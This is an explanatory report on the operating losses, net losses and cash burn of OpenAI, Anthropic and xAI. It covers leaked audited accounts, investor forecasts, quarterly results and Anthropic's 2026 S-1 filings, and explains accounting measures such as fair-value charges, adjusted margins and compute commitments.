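# Operating losses and cash burn of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

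## What counts as a loss: OpenAI's 2025 accounts as an example

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are American companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023, and it has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. All three need large amounts of compute, meaning the chips and data center capacity used to train and run models, and they have relied on investors to fund the costs that their revenue does not cover.

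OpenAI's loss for 2025 was about $8 billion, $20.9 billion, $38.5 billion or $60.4 billion, depending on the measure. News outlets chose different figures. Fortune's article *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (Edwards, 2026) led with the $20.9 billion figure, while Asianet Newsable led with the $38.5 billion figure, rounded up to $39 billion.

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's 2025 accounts comes from a leak. In June 2026 Ed Zitron, an independent journalist and fierce critic of the AI industry, published the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). The Financial Times confirmed the figures with people who knew them and ran its own story. The official accounts may not be public for some time. Before selling shares to the American public, a company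 must file an S-1, a registration document that includes its accounts. OpenAI filed one confidentially on June 8, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*, and later that month it postponed its listing to 2027.

### The operating loss, line by line

An operating loss is the amount by which a period's running costs, research included, exceed its revenue. OpenAI's looked like this:

| | 2024, $ billion | 2025, $ billion | 2024, per $1 of revenue | 2025, per $1 of revenue |
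|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.11 | 1.47 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.00 | 3.37 | 2.60 |
| **Operating loss** | **8.78** | **20.92** | **2.37** | **1.60** |

Revenue here means money earned over twelve months. AI companies more often announce annualized revenue, which is a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. By December 2025 OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualized, but it earned $13.07 billion over the year. Any company that grows this fast will show such a gap, though Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* compared the accounts with OpenAI's earlier claim of $20 billion in annualized revenue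 and suggested "funky business math".

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver its product, which for an AI company mainly means running the models for users. After that cost, OpenAI kept about 43 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025, up from 28 cents the year before. It spent $19.18 billion on research and development, more than the whole year's revenue. On these figures, OpenAI would have lost money even if it had developed no new models, because its costs excluding research and development were $14.8 billion, $1.7 billion more than revenue.

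OpenAI's loss more than doubled in dollars from 2024 to 2025 but fell by a third per dollar of revenue, from $2.37 to $1.60. Nearly all of that improvement came from research spending, which grew about two and a half times while revenue grew three and a half times. Sales and marketing spending grew fivefold, faster than revenue, so it rose from 30 cents per dollar of revenue to 44 cents. The ratio of loss to revenue matters for judging whether the business might one day cover its costs, but investors have to fund the dollar loss in the meantime.

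### Net loss, and a charge that grew with the company's value

Net loss is the bottom line, after interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. In 2024 the extra items hardly mattered: OpenAI had an operating loss of $8.78 billion and a total net loss of $8.84 billion. In 2025 the total net loss was $60.35 billion, almost three times the operating loss, and the reason was a single item of $41.55 billion that Zitron describes as changes in the fair value of convertible interests and a warrant liability. (A warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price.)

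This item is a fair-value charge, a paper loss that a company books when shares it owes rise in value. Until OpenAI became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) in late 2025, its investors held rights to convert their money into a stake rather than ordinary shares. US accounting rules treated those rights as liabilities and required OpenAI to revalue them as its valuation rose, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), relaying the Financial Times.

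Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for a right to convert into a tenth of a company worth $10 billion. A year later the company is worth $30 billion and the right is worth $3 billion. The company's liability to the investor has grown by $2 billion, so it books a $2 billion loss, even though no money has moved and the loss arose only because the company did well. Once the investors swap their rights for ordinary shares, there is no liability left to revalue, which is why the Financial Times reported that the charge should not recur.

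A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the charge was roughly $30 billion, while the accounts show $41.55 billion. The larger figure also includes warrants, which may account for the whole difference, but nobody has published a breakdown.

Adding the fair-value charge to the operating loss gives $62.47 billion, so interest income and other small items must have brought in a net gain of about $2.1 billion to reduce the total to $60.35 billion. OpenAI then assigned $17.87 billion of that loss to "noncontrolling members capital" and $3.95 billion to "redeemable noncontrolling interests", which left the well-known $38.53 billion without changing the company's costs. Zitron wrote of OpenAI "removing" these costs and declined to guess what the items meant. A noncontrolling interest is generally an outside owner's share in a business that a parent company controls. The parent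 reports the business's full loss and then splits it between the outsiders and its own owners, so the $38.53 billion is the part assigned to OpenAI's own owners. It is still unknown who the outsiders were and how OpenAI worked out the split.

The headline "nearly 8X" refers to the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which rose from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. That loss combines the result of running the business with a revaluation of investors' rights, and it also depends on how the total was divided among owners. The operating loss, which grew 2.4 times, is a better measure for judging whether frontier AI can pay for itself.

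### What the 8 billion leaves out

The smallest figure for OpenAI's 2025 loss is an adjusted one of about $8 billion, reported by the Financial Times. An adjusted operating loss leaves out costs the company chooses to exclude, usually stock-based compensation, which is pay in shares and counts as a cost in the accounts but uses no cash. The $8 billion figure excludes the fair-value charge and other non-cash items, including stock-based compensation and Microsoft computing credits. It does not appear in the audited accounts, and Gizmodo attributes it to a person familiar with OpenAI's finances.

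The fair-value charge does not explain all of the roughly $30 billion difference between $38.5 billion and $8 billion. The operating loss of $20.92 billion already excludes that charge, so getting from there to $8 billion means removing roughly $13 billion of other costs (or about $11 billion, starting from the net loss without the fair-value charge). Zitron's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* reports share-based pay of $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025. If the second half was similar, share-based pay accounts for about $5 billion of those other costs, and computing credits and unnamed items make up the rest.

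Only the fair-value charge fits Gizmodo's description of the excluded items as things that "should be one-time costs". Employees who receive shares will expect more next year, and issuing those shares reduces existing shareholders' stakes in the company. Computing credits let OpenAI use Microsoft's machines without paying cash, but the computing was still used, and OpenAI will have to pay for the same work once the credits run out.

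The $8 billion approximates OpenAI's cash burn. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, which is cash spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. When free cash flow is negative, its size is the cash burn, the money a company uses up in a period before raising more. CNBC's sources had already put OpenAI's 2025 cash burn at $8 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Futurism. If a company buys few long-lived assets, its loss excluding non-cash costs should be close to its cash burn, so the match is unsurprising. It is also weak confirmation, because both numbers come from unnamed people who may have relied on the same internal document.

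In the first half of 2025, OpenAI's net loss was again much larger than its cash burn. *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg) reported that OpenAI told shareholders it burned $2.5 billion. Its net loss for those six months was $13.5 billion.

At the end of 2025 OpenAI had just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it cash. Cape Fear Advisors divided about $25 billion of cash by the $20.92 billion operating loss and got roughly a year of runway. That calculation counts non-cash costs as cash spending. At the reported burn of $8 billion a year, the cash would have lasted about three years if spending had stayed at its 2025 pace, but OpenAI itself forecast that it would not. Both estimates were soon out of date because the company raised $122 billion in early 2026. By March 31 it held more than $73 billion in cash and marketable securities, according to *Running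 Dry* (Zitron, 2026).

### Half the costs went to Microsoft

Microsoft is both a large shareholder in OpenAI and its main supplier of compute. OpenAI's 2025 expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion, half of its total expenses. Of this, $10.59 billion was for research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly model training, and $6.05 billion was for cost of revenue. The rest was $527 million for sales and marketing and $42 million for administration. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft received 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue and 55 percent of its research and development spending.

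Cost of revenue probably includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue as well as the bill for running ChatGPT. Anyone estimating what it costs to serve a user would need to separate the two, because the revenue share is set by a business deal and would not fall if chips got cheaper. Zitron did not publish a split.

Not all of it was cash, either. The sums that Zitron writes OpenAI "paid" Microsoft are expenses, and OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. Computing credits would have covered another part.

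Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million during the year, and SoftBank, another large investor, paid it $867 million. These two shareholders provided about 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

### Renting compute and buying chips

OpenAI mostly rents its computing capacity. Dina (2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, states in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that the company's capital expenditure was only $46 million in the first quarter of 2026, and that it had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities at the end of March. A company that buys its chips can spend the same cash and report a very different operating result, because it records the cost as depreciation over several years.

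Two hypothetical labs each have revenue of $3 billion and staff and other costs of $1 billion. Each spends $4 billion on compute in its first year. One rents a data center for a year, and the other buys chips that it expects to last four years.

| First year, $ billion | Renter | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3 | 3 |
| Staff and other costs | 1 | 1 |
| Compute cost in the accounts | 4 (rent) | 1 (depreciation) |
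| **Operating result** | **−2** | **+1** |
| Cash from operations | −2 | +2 |
| Capital expenditure | 0 | 4 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−2** | **−2** |

Both labs burned $2 billion, yet the renter reports a loss and the buyer a profit. The profit is legitimate because the buyer still has chips with three years of life in them, whereas the renter has to pay again in January. But it depends on management's guess about how long the chips will stay useful. If newer chips make them worthless after two years, the true yearly cost was $2 billion and there was no profit. So OpenAI's operating loss is not directly comparable with that of xAI, which runs its own data centers. Cash burn is the fairer comparison, although it makes a buyer look much worse in the year of purchase.

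OpenAI's 2025 loss also leaves out almost all of what the company has promised to pay later for rented compute. Dina reports that OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, most of them for compute, that did not count as debt. A compute commitment is a contract to pay for future capacity, and much of the money is owed whether or not the company uses that capacity. Accountants generally do not record a service as a debt until the supplier has delivered it, so the cost enters the operating loss year by year as the data centers come into use.

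### How far to trust audited figures from a leak

In an audit, an outside firm tests whether a company's accounts follow the accounting rules and are free of errors large enough to mislead. Deloitte, for example, certified that the 2024 statements of OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary, give "a true and fair view" of the company's assets, liabilities, financial position and profit. Such an opinion is good evidence that revenue and costs are real and are recorded in the right year. It does not cover forecasts or the adjusted figures that people quote to reporters. Some audited numbers are also estimates, including the $41.55 billion charge, which depends on what OpenAI was worth when its shares had no stock market price.

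The leaker may also have picked the worst pages, but there are fairly good signs that the accounts are reliable. The 2025 revenue agrees with what CNBC's sources had reported months earlier. The 2024 revenue agrees with OpenAI's statement to shareholders that its sales of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 were about 16 percent higher than in all of 2024. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* also points out that Zitron, who published the accounts, had earlier accused OpenAI of grossly inflating its sales, and the audited revenue suggests that it did not. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, still reserved judgment until the company publishes its own version.

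The bigger problem is that Zitron's June article left out the notes to the accounts and the cash-flow statement. The notes to audited accounts set out the accounting policies and break down the large items, and a reader would look there for the terms of the noncontrolling interests and the details of OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. The cash-flow statement would list share-based pay, depreciation and capital expenditure for the year, so anyone could use it to check whether the $8 billion was a fair account of the cash OpenAI used.

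## Leaked forecasts and quarterly figures, and how they turned out

The leaked audited accounts stop at December 2025. Public information about later results and the labs' expected losses comes mostly from documents that the companies give to shareholders, prospective investors and suppliers. Someone who has such a document shows or describes it to a reporter at The Information (a subscription technology news site), The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, Bloomberg or Reuters. Other outlets then rewrite the story, and the rewrite is often the only version outside a paywall.

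Leaked figures are weaker evidence than a securities filing. No auditor has checked them, the company decided what went into the document, and the leaker decided what to pass on. Many of the documents were meant to attract investors, which gave the company a reason to show fast growth and a believable date for profit. News reports of the figures may also cite no source. Reuters' *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports* (2025) noted this about The Information's September 2025 report of that forecast.

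It is also often unclear what a figure measures. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product. Babu and Rooprai (2026) report in *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* that OpenAI told investors its "adjusted" gross margin fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025. The audited accounts imply that gross margin rose from 28 percent to 43 percent over the same period. Both can be true if the adjusted figure counts different costs.

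### OpenAI's forecasts, from early 2025 to December 2026

The table shows OpenAI's annual cash flow as the company forecast it on four occasions, with cash burn as a negative number. The Information reported the first three forecasts, which are taken here from The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) and *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The fourth comes directly from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

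| Cash flow, $ billion | Early 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 (result) | |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | |
| **Sum, 2026–2030** | **+14** | **−69** | **−179** | |

In early 2025, OpenAI expected to take in slightly more cash than it spent over the second half of the decade. A year later, it expected to burn $179 billion. Positive cash flow for 2030 stayed at about $40 billion in each version of the forecast, even as the figures for earlier years got worse and the first positive year slipped from 2029 to 2030. The 2030 figure therefore looks more like a target than a prediction. The latest break-even date that has leaked is also 2030.

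The September 2025 revision produced the $115 billion figure, about $80 billion more than the previous forecast for the same years. The yearly numbers add up to it within rounding. (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forecasts Spending Will Jump to $115 Billion Through 2029* (2025) reports that the earlier forecast had positive cash flow of $2 billion for 2029 instead of $12 billion, but only the larger number is consistent with the $80 billion difference.) The main cause of the increase was compute. OpenAI planned to spend nearly $100 billion by 2030 on its own data centers and chips, and training in 2025 was running about $2 billion over budget. The Decoder also lists $20 billion of extra stock-based compensation through 2030, a non-cash cost.

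The Wall Street Journal obtained investor documents from the summer of 2025 that seem to contain the same plan. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, relays their forecasts of a "net loss" of $9 billion for 2025, an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and meaningful profits by 2030. The documents put burn at 57 percent of revenue in 2026 and 2027, which nearly matches The Information's figures ($17 billion on $30 billion of revenue, then $35 billion on $60 billion). OpenAI was therefore forecasting both an operating loss of about $74 billion and a cash burn of $47 billion for 2028, so headlines that quoted different measures differed by about $27 billion without contradicting each other.

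OpenAI's cost of inference, which means running finished models for users, quadrupled in 2025. Demand exceeded the company's expectations, so it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice, and its adjusted gross margin was 33 percent against a target of 46 percent. By February 2026 OpenAI also planned to spend more on training, with $32 billion in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. It raised its revenue forecast through 2030 by about 27 percent, but almost all of the increase was in the later years. The forecast for 2026 stayed at $30 billion and the one for 2027 rose from $60 billion to about $62 billion, while expected cash burn for those two years rose by $30 billion.

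The February forecast put the cost of running and training the models at $665 billion before subtracting any revenue, according to The Information's report by Sri Muppidi and Stephanie Palazzolo. The expected cash burn was less than a third of that. The Decoder, however, reported the forecast as a "cumulative cash burn of $665 billion".

Two later forecasts for 2026 to 2030 have leaked only as totals. In May 2026 OpenAI projected negative free cash flow of about $305 billion for the period, and in July it projected $278 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan objects to headlines that treated the July figure as alarming, because it was $27 billion better than May's, but it was also about $100 billion worse than February's, assuming that both count the same things. The most likely reason is that OpenAI now plans to spend more on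 compute. In February it told investors to expect around $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, and the July presentation had $856 billion for compute and infrastructure, though Stan warns that "compute and infrastructure" may be a broader category.

*OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026), which relays the Financial Times, attributes the improvement between May and July partly to better sales than OpenAI had expected. The July presentation forecast revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, with a total of about $840 billion over the five years. Compute and infrastructure alone would cost slightly more, at $856 billion. Partners finance much of the construction, as Stan points out, so some of that spending does not appear in OpenAI's free cash flow when the building happens. OpenAI presumably pays for it later, as rent. The presentation was for a computing deal,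 and the other side would want to see both a large need for compute and the means to pay for it.

OpenAI revised its forecast in December 2026 after spending accelerated in the second half of the year. It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, 80 percent more than the $25 billion it forecast in February, and $40 billion in 2027. The two-year total has barely changed, at $85 billion compared with $82 billion in February. But the February forecast assumed 2027 revenue of $62 billion, while the new one depends on about $105 billion, three times the 2026 figure of $35 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

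### OpenAI's 2026 quarters

OpenAI does not publish quarterly results, but it shares them with investors, and the main figures leak within days or weeks. The first-quarter figures below come from The Information, via The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* and *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. Most of the rest come from The Wall Street Journal, via Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Q2 revenue rose 18% sequentially to $6.7 billion* and Dina's (2026) *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

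| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Stock-based compensation | 2.3 | 2.2 (implied) | 2.6 |
| **Operating loss** | **9.3** | **12.3** | **13.5** |
| Adjusted loss per $1 of revenue | 1.22 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| Operating loss per $1 of revenue | 1.63 | 1.84 | 1.35 |

The adjusted figures leave out stock-based compensation, which the Journal's sources put at $2.6 billion for the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding it to the adjusted loss of $10.9 billion gives $13.5 billion, which matches the operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock pay, that the Financial Times reported separately. The first-quarter figures are also consistent. An adjusted margin of −122 percent on $5.7 billion of revenue is a loss of $7.0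 billion, and stock pay brings it to the reported $9.3 billion. Leaked figures this consistent probably come from real documents, but their consistency doesn't show whether an auditor would accept them.

News reports of the third quarter emphasized that the adjusted operating margin had improved from −150 percent to −109 percent while the loss itself grew. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion from the second quarter and adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. The margin improved because this was well below the second quarter's average of $2.50 of cost per dollar of revenue, but the loss grew because it was still more than a dollar.

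Measuring from the second quarter also makes the third look better, because the second was the worst of the three. Over the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI's operating loss came to about $35.1 billion on $22.4 billion of revenue. That is $1.57 for each dollar of revenue, almost the same as the $1.60 in 2025, even though the business had grown enormously. The third quarter may be the start of an improvement. Bloomberg's sources credited the growth to new models, AI agents and aggressive price cuts, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that the enterprise business had doubled in the quarter and now brought in more than half of revenue. But price cuts are an expensive way to grow, and one good quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

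OpenAI's net loss for the first quarter of 2026 was over $21.3 billion, of which $12.4 billion came from revaluing investors' rights. The same kind of fair-value charge inflated the 2025 net loss. The Financial Times had reported that it should not recur, but some of those rights were evidently still on the books in early 2026.

OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter, about half its adjusted operating loss. If it burns $45 billion for the year, the other three quarters must average almost $14 billion each, more than the adjusted operating loss in either of the two quarters reported so far. Buying equipment or paying suppliers in advance could push cash burn above the operating loss, because both use cash before the expense is counted in that loss.

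OpenAI held about $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March and now expects to burn about $81 billion between then and the end of 2027. It has to raise the remaining $8 billion or so from investors or lenders. In early December, OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round, which it had already scaled back, and had given investors more time, according to Dina.

### The missing $20 billion of annualized revenue

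Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* at the end of September 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the Financial Times, citing documents OpenAI had shared with its backers, reported that the September figure was close to $50 billion. Some coverage, such as *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* in Hürriyet Daily News, described this as $20 billion less than investors "had been led to believe".

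Mills (2026) explained the same day, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the two figures count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use an Anthropic model, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer. Investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so someone "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue to $70 billion using Anthropic's method.

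The size of OpenAI's adjustment is surprising, even though a like-for-like comparison is reasonable. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 percent of what it earns through them, and those sales were half its revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Deducting the partners' cut would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8 percent, whereas adding it back raised OpenAI's by 40 percent. If the $70 billion figure faithfully applied Anthropic's method, OpenAI's partners must keep far more of each sale than Anthropic's do.

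Grossing up adds the same amount to revenue and to costs, so the accounting method changes every ratio but not the dollar loss. With a 40 percent uplift, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would have been $14 billion instead of $10 billion, and its adjusted margin would have been −78 percent instead of −109 percent. Comparisons of margins between OpenAI and Anthropic need to allow for this.

OpenAI's later statements support the lower figure. On its third-quarter call, it told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. Bloomberg reported in October that OpenAI expected this to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). The December forecast of $35 billion in full-year revenue makes that look doubtful, because it leaves about $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter, which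 is what OpenAI would earn if it stayed at September's pace. Steady growth to $70 billion would bring in about $15 billion that quarter.

### Anthropic and xAI

Leaked forecasts for Anthropic have mostly been too cautious. The 2025 documents that Smith describes projected that its cash burn would fall to about a third of revenue in 2026 and 9 percent in 2027, and that it would break even in 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic was telling investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Revenue for the quarter was $11.6 billion, with a small adjusted operating profit, according to the Journal.

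This does not quite mean that Anthropic broke even two years early. The Financial Times reported that the profit figures Anthropic gave investors excluded stock-based compensation, and a company can have an operating profit while still burning cash. Mills adds that the second quarter mostly came before a series of computing deals that will cost Anthropic hundreds of billions of dollars.

Much less information is available about xAI. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that it was burning about $1 billion in cash a month. That was the rate at one point in time, and because xAI builds its own data centers, its cash burn can be much higher in a month with a large chip delivery than in the next. The figure also can't be checked against xAI's operating loss, because it includes this spending on data centers.

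### Forecast against outcome

OpenAI burned about $8 billion of cash in 2025, slightly less than the $9 billion it had forecast and close to its adjusted loss for the year. The forecast was labelled a "net loss" and came from subtracting $22 billion of spending from $13 billion of sales, but The Information's version of the plan lists the same $9 billion as cash burn. The audited accounts show an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a far larger net loss, but they include $34 billion of costs, many of which used no cash. Babu and Rooprai report that OpenAI "spent" $8 billion against a $9 billion target, which must also mean burn, since total spending was much higher.

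| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue, 2025 | $13 billion (September 2025) | $13.1 billion |
| OpenAI cash burn, 2025 | $7 billion (early 2025), $9 billion (September 2025) | About $8 billion |
| OpenAI adjusted gross margin, 2025 | 46% | 33% |
| OpenAI revenue, 2026 | $30 billion (September 2025 and February 2026), $36 billion (July 2026) | About $35 billion expected |
| OpenAI cash burn, 2026 | $8 billion (early 2025), $17 billion (September 2025), $25 billion (February 2026) | About $45 billion expected |
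| Anthropic revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion (May 2026) | $11.6 billion |
| Anthropic operating profit, second quarter of 2026 | $559 million (May 2026) | Small profit, adjusted |

OpenAI has forecast revenue well, and its misses were usually too low. It underestimated spending by much more. Revenue plus cash burn gives a rough figure for spending. By that measure, OpenAI expected in September 2025 to spend $47 billion in 2026, and it now expects to spend $80 billion. Its revenue forecast for 2026 has risen by $5 billion. The forecasts for 2025 held up better, but the September one was made when most of the year was over.

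The same calculation for 2027 gives $145 billion of spending, of which revenue would cover $105 billion. If revenue reached only the $62 billion that OpenAI forecast in February and spending did not fall, the company would burn about $83 billion instead of $40 billion. Some costs would fall, because fewer paying users need less computing, but OpenAI owes much of its compute bill regardless of demand.

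## What Anthropic's and SpaceX's filings show

Anthropic and SpaceX now file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so outsiders no longer have to piece together their results from leaks. A company is legally liable for false statements in these filings, and an outside firm must audit the annual figures. The quarterly figures are unaudited, which makes them somewhat weaker evidence.

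SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on October 26, with results through June. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results, and two more amendments followed in November. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Trading was due to start on the Nasdaq the next day.

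### Anthropic's results since 2024

The annual figures below come from a draft of the S-1 that Reuters saw in September, as relayed in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The second- and third-quarter figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

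| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 0.4 | 4.59 | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Running costs | about 3.4 | 12.65 | 6.40 | 10.58 | 17.52 |
| **Operating result** | **−2.98** | **−8.06** | **−1.67** | **+0.97** | **−0.57** |
| Operating result per $1 of revenue | about −8 | −1.76 | −0.35 | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Adjusted operating margin | | | −13% | +19% | +15% |

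In 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 per dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was losing 3 cents per dollar of revenue and OpenAI was losing $1.35. Anthropic's method of counting partner sales makes its ratio look slightly better, but its total loss that quarter was also much smaller, at $567 million compared with OpenAI's $13.5 billion.

Most of the improvement came from revenue growing faster than compute costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic brought in less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it brought in $2.08, with $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute costs.

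The second-quarter profit was also higher than the leaks had suggested. Operating profit was $974 million after stock-based compensation, compared with the $559 million Anthropic had forecast in May, and adjusted profit was about $2.2 billion. The quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

### How a third-quarter loss became a 15 percent margin

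Anthropic reported both an operating loss and a 15 percent adjusted operating margin for the third quarter. The adjusted figure excludes stock-based compensation and non-cash charitable contributions. Those contributions were unusually large because Anthropic booked $2.0 billion for a program that matches employees' donations.

| Third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −0.57 |
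| Add back the donation-matching charge | +2.0 |
| Operating result without that charge | +1.4 |
| Add back stock-based compensation (implied) | about +1.1 |
| **Adjusted operating profit (15% of revenue)** | **about +2.5** |

The stock-based compensation figure is the amount needed to reach 15 percent of $16.96 billion. Because Anthropic rounds the margin, the true amount could be between about $1.0 billion and $1.2 billion.

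The middle line of the table is probably the fairest measure of the quarter. It counts pay in shares as a cost and excludes only a charge that has little to do with selling or developing AI models. By this measure, Anthropic made $1.4 billion, or about 8 percent of revenue, roughly the same as its second-quarter operating margin. The comparison slightly favors the third quarter, since the second-quarter figure may also include some charitable charges. The matching costs could return if employees keep donating shares.

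The adjusted margin, which excludes the donation charge, fell from 19 to 15 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes the fall largely to expensive short-term compute. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on compute under short-term commitments, nearly as much as its total compute spending in the second quarter. It told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

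Anthropic did not give the price difference in that statement. If the same capacity had cost 12 percent less under a long contract, Anthropic would have saved $600 million and had no operating loss, even with the donation charge. But a long contract requires Anthropic to keep paying if demand falls.

Price cuts also reduced the margin. Contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew 47 percent, down from 144 percent the quarter before. On the adjusted figures, each extra dollar of revenue came with about 94 cents of extra cost, compared with an average cost of 81 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter. OpenAI's extra revenue that quarter came with about $1.24 of cost per dollar.

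### A $104 billion net loss and positive cash flow

Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, a total of $104 billion over nine months. Its operating loss over the same period was $1.26 billion.

Most of the difference is a fair-value charge like the one in OpenAI's 2025 accounts. Anthropic recorded the charge because its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, gained value along with the company. The charge was $72.4 billion in the first half, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). In 2025, a charge of about $34 billion made up most of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss.

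The charge and the operating loss account for $73.1 billion of the first-half net loss. The remaining $7.6 billion or so must come from further items below the operating line, such as interest, tax or other financial instruments. For the third quarter, Nolan attributes most of the $23.3 billion to the notes but gives no exact amount.

The charge used no cash. If the company's value fell while the notes were outstanding, it would book a paper gain instead and might report a net profit in a bad quarter. The net loss therefore gives almost no information about whether selling Claude covers its costs.

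Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. It spent $482 million on long-lived assets, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. OpenAI, by comparison, burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter.

Anthropic's cash from operations was $4.6 billion higher than its operating result for the same six months. About half of that gap is stock-based compensation and charitable contributions, which used no cash. The rest probably includes depreciation, interest on Anthropic's large cash balance, and timing, since a fast-growing company can collect from customers before it pays suppliers. Timing gains shrink when growth slows, so this free cash flow may overstate what the business can generate in a more ordinary year.

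### Commitments of $900 billion

On September 30, 2026, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. In the November share sale, Anthropic itself sold 956 million shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees. The two amounts total about $226 billion.

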